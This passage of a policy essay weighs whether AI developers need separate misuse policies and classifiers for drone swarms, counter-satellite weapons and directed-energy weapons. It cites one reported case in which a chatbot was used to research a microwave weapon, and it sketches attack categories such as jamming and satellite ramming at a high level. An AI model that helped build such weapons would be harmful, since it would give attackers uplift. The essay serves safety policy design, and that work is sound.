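Armed forces mostly want directed-energy weapons for shooting down drones. Israel's defence ministry said in May 2025 that its forces had used prototype lasers to destroy hostile drones in combat. In April 2025, Britain said its soldiers had defeated two drone swarms in one engagement with a radio-frequency weapon, which disrupts electronics much as a microwave weapon does. That August, the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single pulse at a demonstration in Indiana. These accounts come from the weapons' owners and makers, who had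 reasons to publicise successes.

Lasers can also dazzle or damage satellites. France and Germany have shown interest in non-destructive lasers for use against satellites, according to the Secure World Foundation.

The main obstacle to building a directed-energy weapon is hardware. The weapon needs a great deal of power, good cooling and, for a laser, precise optics. A model could explain published research or write software that keeps a beam on a moving target, but it can't supply the power, cooling or optics. The one known misuse case, the Chinese intelligence writer who studied a microwave weapon with Claude, involved reports and briefings. No developer has published an evaluation of help with these weapons.

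A small group can still misuse a laser. Pilots reported more than 12,000 laser strikes to the US aviation authority in 2024, many of them probably from handheld devices, and a brief flash can distract a pilot during landing. But the people responsible needed no engineering help. A stronger laser can permanently blind someone or burn out a satellite's camera, but each beam affects only what it hits, so there is no obvious way for a chatbot user to kill thousands of people with lasers.

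A broad classifier would affect a lot of legitimate work. Factories cut and weld with powerful lasers, surgeons correct eyesight with weaker ones, and engineers build microwave transmitters for radar and communications. The classifier might also block people working on drone defense. Anthropic says that more capable models have helped defenders in cybersecurity and that researchers need to find out whether they can do the same in physical security. Directed energy is one of the more promising areas for that research.

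### Twelve verdicts

The verdicts in the table below are inferences from each view's logic and the evidence so far. No company or campaigner has published them. "Yes" means the view supports a separate hazard category now, including at least some tests or classifiers.

| Technology | Strict catastrophe test | Early naming | Ban on purposes | Government lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Not yet: a small group has no clear route to thousands of deaths | Yes: investigators found an attempt, and models are getting better at the software | No: a ban on weapons work already covers armed drones | Depends on the list: export law names swarms, AI law doesn't |
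| Counter-satellite weapons | No new category: missiles need a state's hardware, and cyber and nuclear rules cover the rest of the severe harm | Watch and test: people have asked about jamming, but nobody is known to have built a weapon with a model | No for missiles: they are plainly weapons. Jamming may need its own clause | Depends on the list: export law spreads them over several entries, AI law doesn't name them |
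| Directed-energy weapons | No: the hardware is demanding and the harm is local | Not yet: the known case was research into someone else's weapon | No: a ban on weapons work covers them, and ordinary lasers should stay outside it | Depends on the list: export law has a category, AI law doesn't |

Supporters of all four views could accept handling satellite hacking under existing cybersecurity rules. They could also mostly agree about directed energy, since only someone who copied the export lists literally would build a separate laser classifier today.

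The views differ most on drone swarms, and the choice of threshold for severe harm could settle much of the disagreement. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people. If each drone in an attack killed that many, 17 drones would exceed the 50 deaths that OpenAI's governance framework counts as severe. Killing 2,000 people, a low reading of the "thousands" in its Preparedness Framework, would take almost 700 drones, all of which would have to get through. A small group could conceivably manage the first attack but not the second. A company that used the 50-death threshold for all its decisions would have a good case for giving drone swarms their own misuse policy, although it would still need a better test of uplift.

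How much a model appears to help also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, when few people outside armed forces and specialist companies could obtain a drone that guided itself to a target, so the model's help looks new. The uplift would look much smaller compared with what a buyer can get in 2026, including ready-made tracking modules.

Financial loss could change the verdict on counter-satellite weapons even if nobody died. By RTI's estimate, losses from a complete GPS failure would pass the $1 billion mark in OpenAI's governance framework after about a day. The failure would have to last more than six months for losses to reach $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions". The case for a separate category would still depend on someone explaining how a model could help cause such a failure by a route that cyber and nuclear safeguards don't already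 cover.

Supporters of early naming have to decide whether curiosity counts as a sign of misuse. If it does, the questions about jamming and microwave weapons would be enough to promote both technologies, and developers would be monitoring people who read about defence. It makes more sense to start testing when there is credible interest and to add a classifier when someone tries to build something.

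AI developers would be mistaken to wait for headlines before deciding whether counter-satellite weapons need their own misuse policy. Swope, Bingen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Space Threat Assessment 2025* that the preceding year could seem to have produced few dramatic developments. A year later, Samson and Brett (2026) reported in *The Counterspace Surge* that the Secure World Foundation's survey had grown by 90 pages. The extra pages show only that there was more to describe, but a developer that followed only the news would probably have missed much of it.

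Jamming is a weak spot for purpose bans. A customer who designs a missile to hit a satellite is clearly developing a weapon, but one who designs a GPS jammer may argue that it hurts nobody and isn't a weapon. Operating a jammer is illegal in the United States and many other countries, so a general ban on illegal activity may cover it. It would be safer to explicitly prohibit deliberate interference with navigation and communications signals, with an exception for authorised testing.

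### Swarming or choosing targets

Drone swarms are the strongest candidate of the three for their own policy, but "drone swarm" is a poor name for what makes them dangerous. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration in Maryland by the software company Auterion. An operator selected five points on an old tank and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk instead of explosives.

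Several drones attacked together in Maryland, but a person chose the target, whereas the drone in Zaporizhzhia attacked alone and chose its own. Both kinds of software could help someone kill people, but a hazard category for drone swarms would cover only the Maryland kind, and a category for autonomous targeting would do roughly the opposite.

"Autonomous" is also hard to define. The headline of Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, doesn't fit well with The Insider's account, in which operators picked the petrol station. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose a target but relied on a map drawn by a person. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight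 in a test around mid-2024, which would be a clearer case if confirmed.

A category defined by autonomy could easily become too broad. It could include the Israeli Harpy drone, which was homing in on radars by itself in the late 1980s. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Harpy, though their criteria would exclude it because they require modern AI to play a part in targeting. But those criteria could also exclude a program that divides an attack among twenty drones after a person has chosen every target.

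Coordination deserves attention even when a person chooses the targets. Fink and Westlake describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack. Kupriienko agrees that a human should be responsible, but says an operator can't step in when a swarm goes wrong, as they could with a single drone. The person who assigns the task has to make sure beforehand that no civilians are in the area. If Kupriienko is right, approval before launch gives much less protection than approval of each strike.

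It is therefore better to define a misuse policy by a set of functions: choosing a target, steering a weapon onto it, and dividing an attack among several weapons. A swarm usually involves at least two of them. A developer could build one hazard category around these functions, with drones as the main examples, and treat larger numbers of drones as more concerning.

The definition should cover much more than the command to fire. Shoker recalls that Google defended its 2018 work on a Pentagon project by calling its object-recognition software "non-offensive", and points out that the trigger involves less AI than any other part of an autonomous weapon. By the time a weapon fires, other software has already found and ranked the target.

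If the classifier looked only for these functions, it would flag too many civilians, since warehouses also divide tasks among robots and rescue drones also search for people. It would have to look for a function together with some sign of a weapon, such as a warhead, a military target or a planned collision. Like any narrow category, this one would miss customers who hid every such sign.

### Dividing up the satellites

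Counter-satellite weapons would work badly as a single category, because an expert in malware may know nothing about rockets. A developer could assign each kind of attack to people who already handle something similar:

- cyberattacks on satellites and ground stations to the cybersecurity team;
- missiles, and spacecraft meant to ram or disable others, to the conventional weapons team;
- nuclear weapons in space to the nuclear team;
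- jamming and spoofing to whoever enforces a new clause on signal interference.

This would need one new clause and no new classifier at first, and it would let the developer match its restrictions to the danger. Someone asking how GPS spoofing works should usually get an answer, while someone who wants to take over another company's satellite should face the same checks as any other customer asking to break into a computer.

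Verified access would be easier to arrange for satellites than for drones, because satellite operators generally need a radio licence and permission to launch. A company that repairs satellites therefore has official documents to show. A student working on a docking simulation would have fewer documents, and should be able to get ordinary help without applying for verified access.

The conventional weapons team could also borrow a test from civilian debris removal and measure whether a model can write software that guides a simulated spacecraft to a tumbling, unresponsive satellite. A high score would show that software was no longer much of an obstacle. It wouldn't prove that the model could help an attacker, who would still need a spacecraft, so the company should ask outside experts how many groups could obtain the rest of what an attack requires.

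Splitting the work has one serious drawback. An attacker might jam a satellite's signals while hacking its ground station, and each team could see only a minor incident. The developer should therefore make one person responsible for reading flagged cases about satellites from every team, even if that person has no separate classifier to run.
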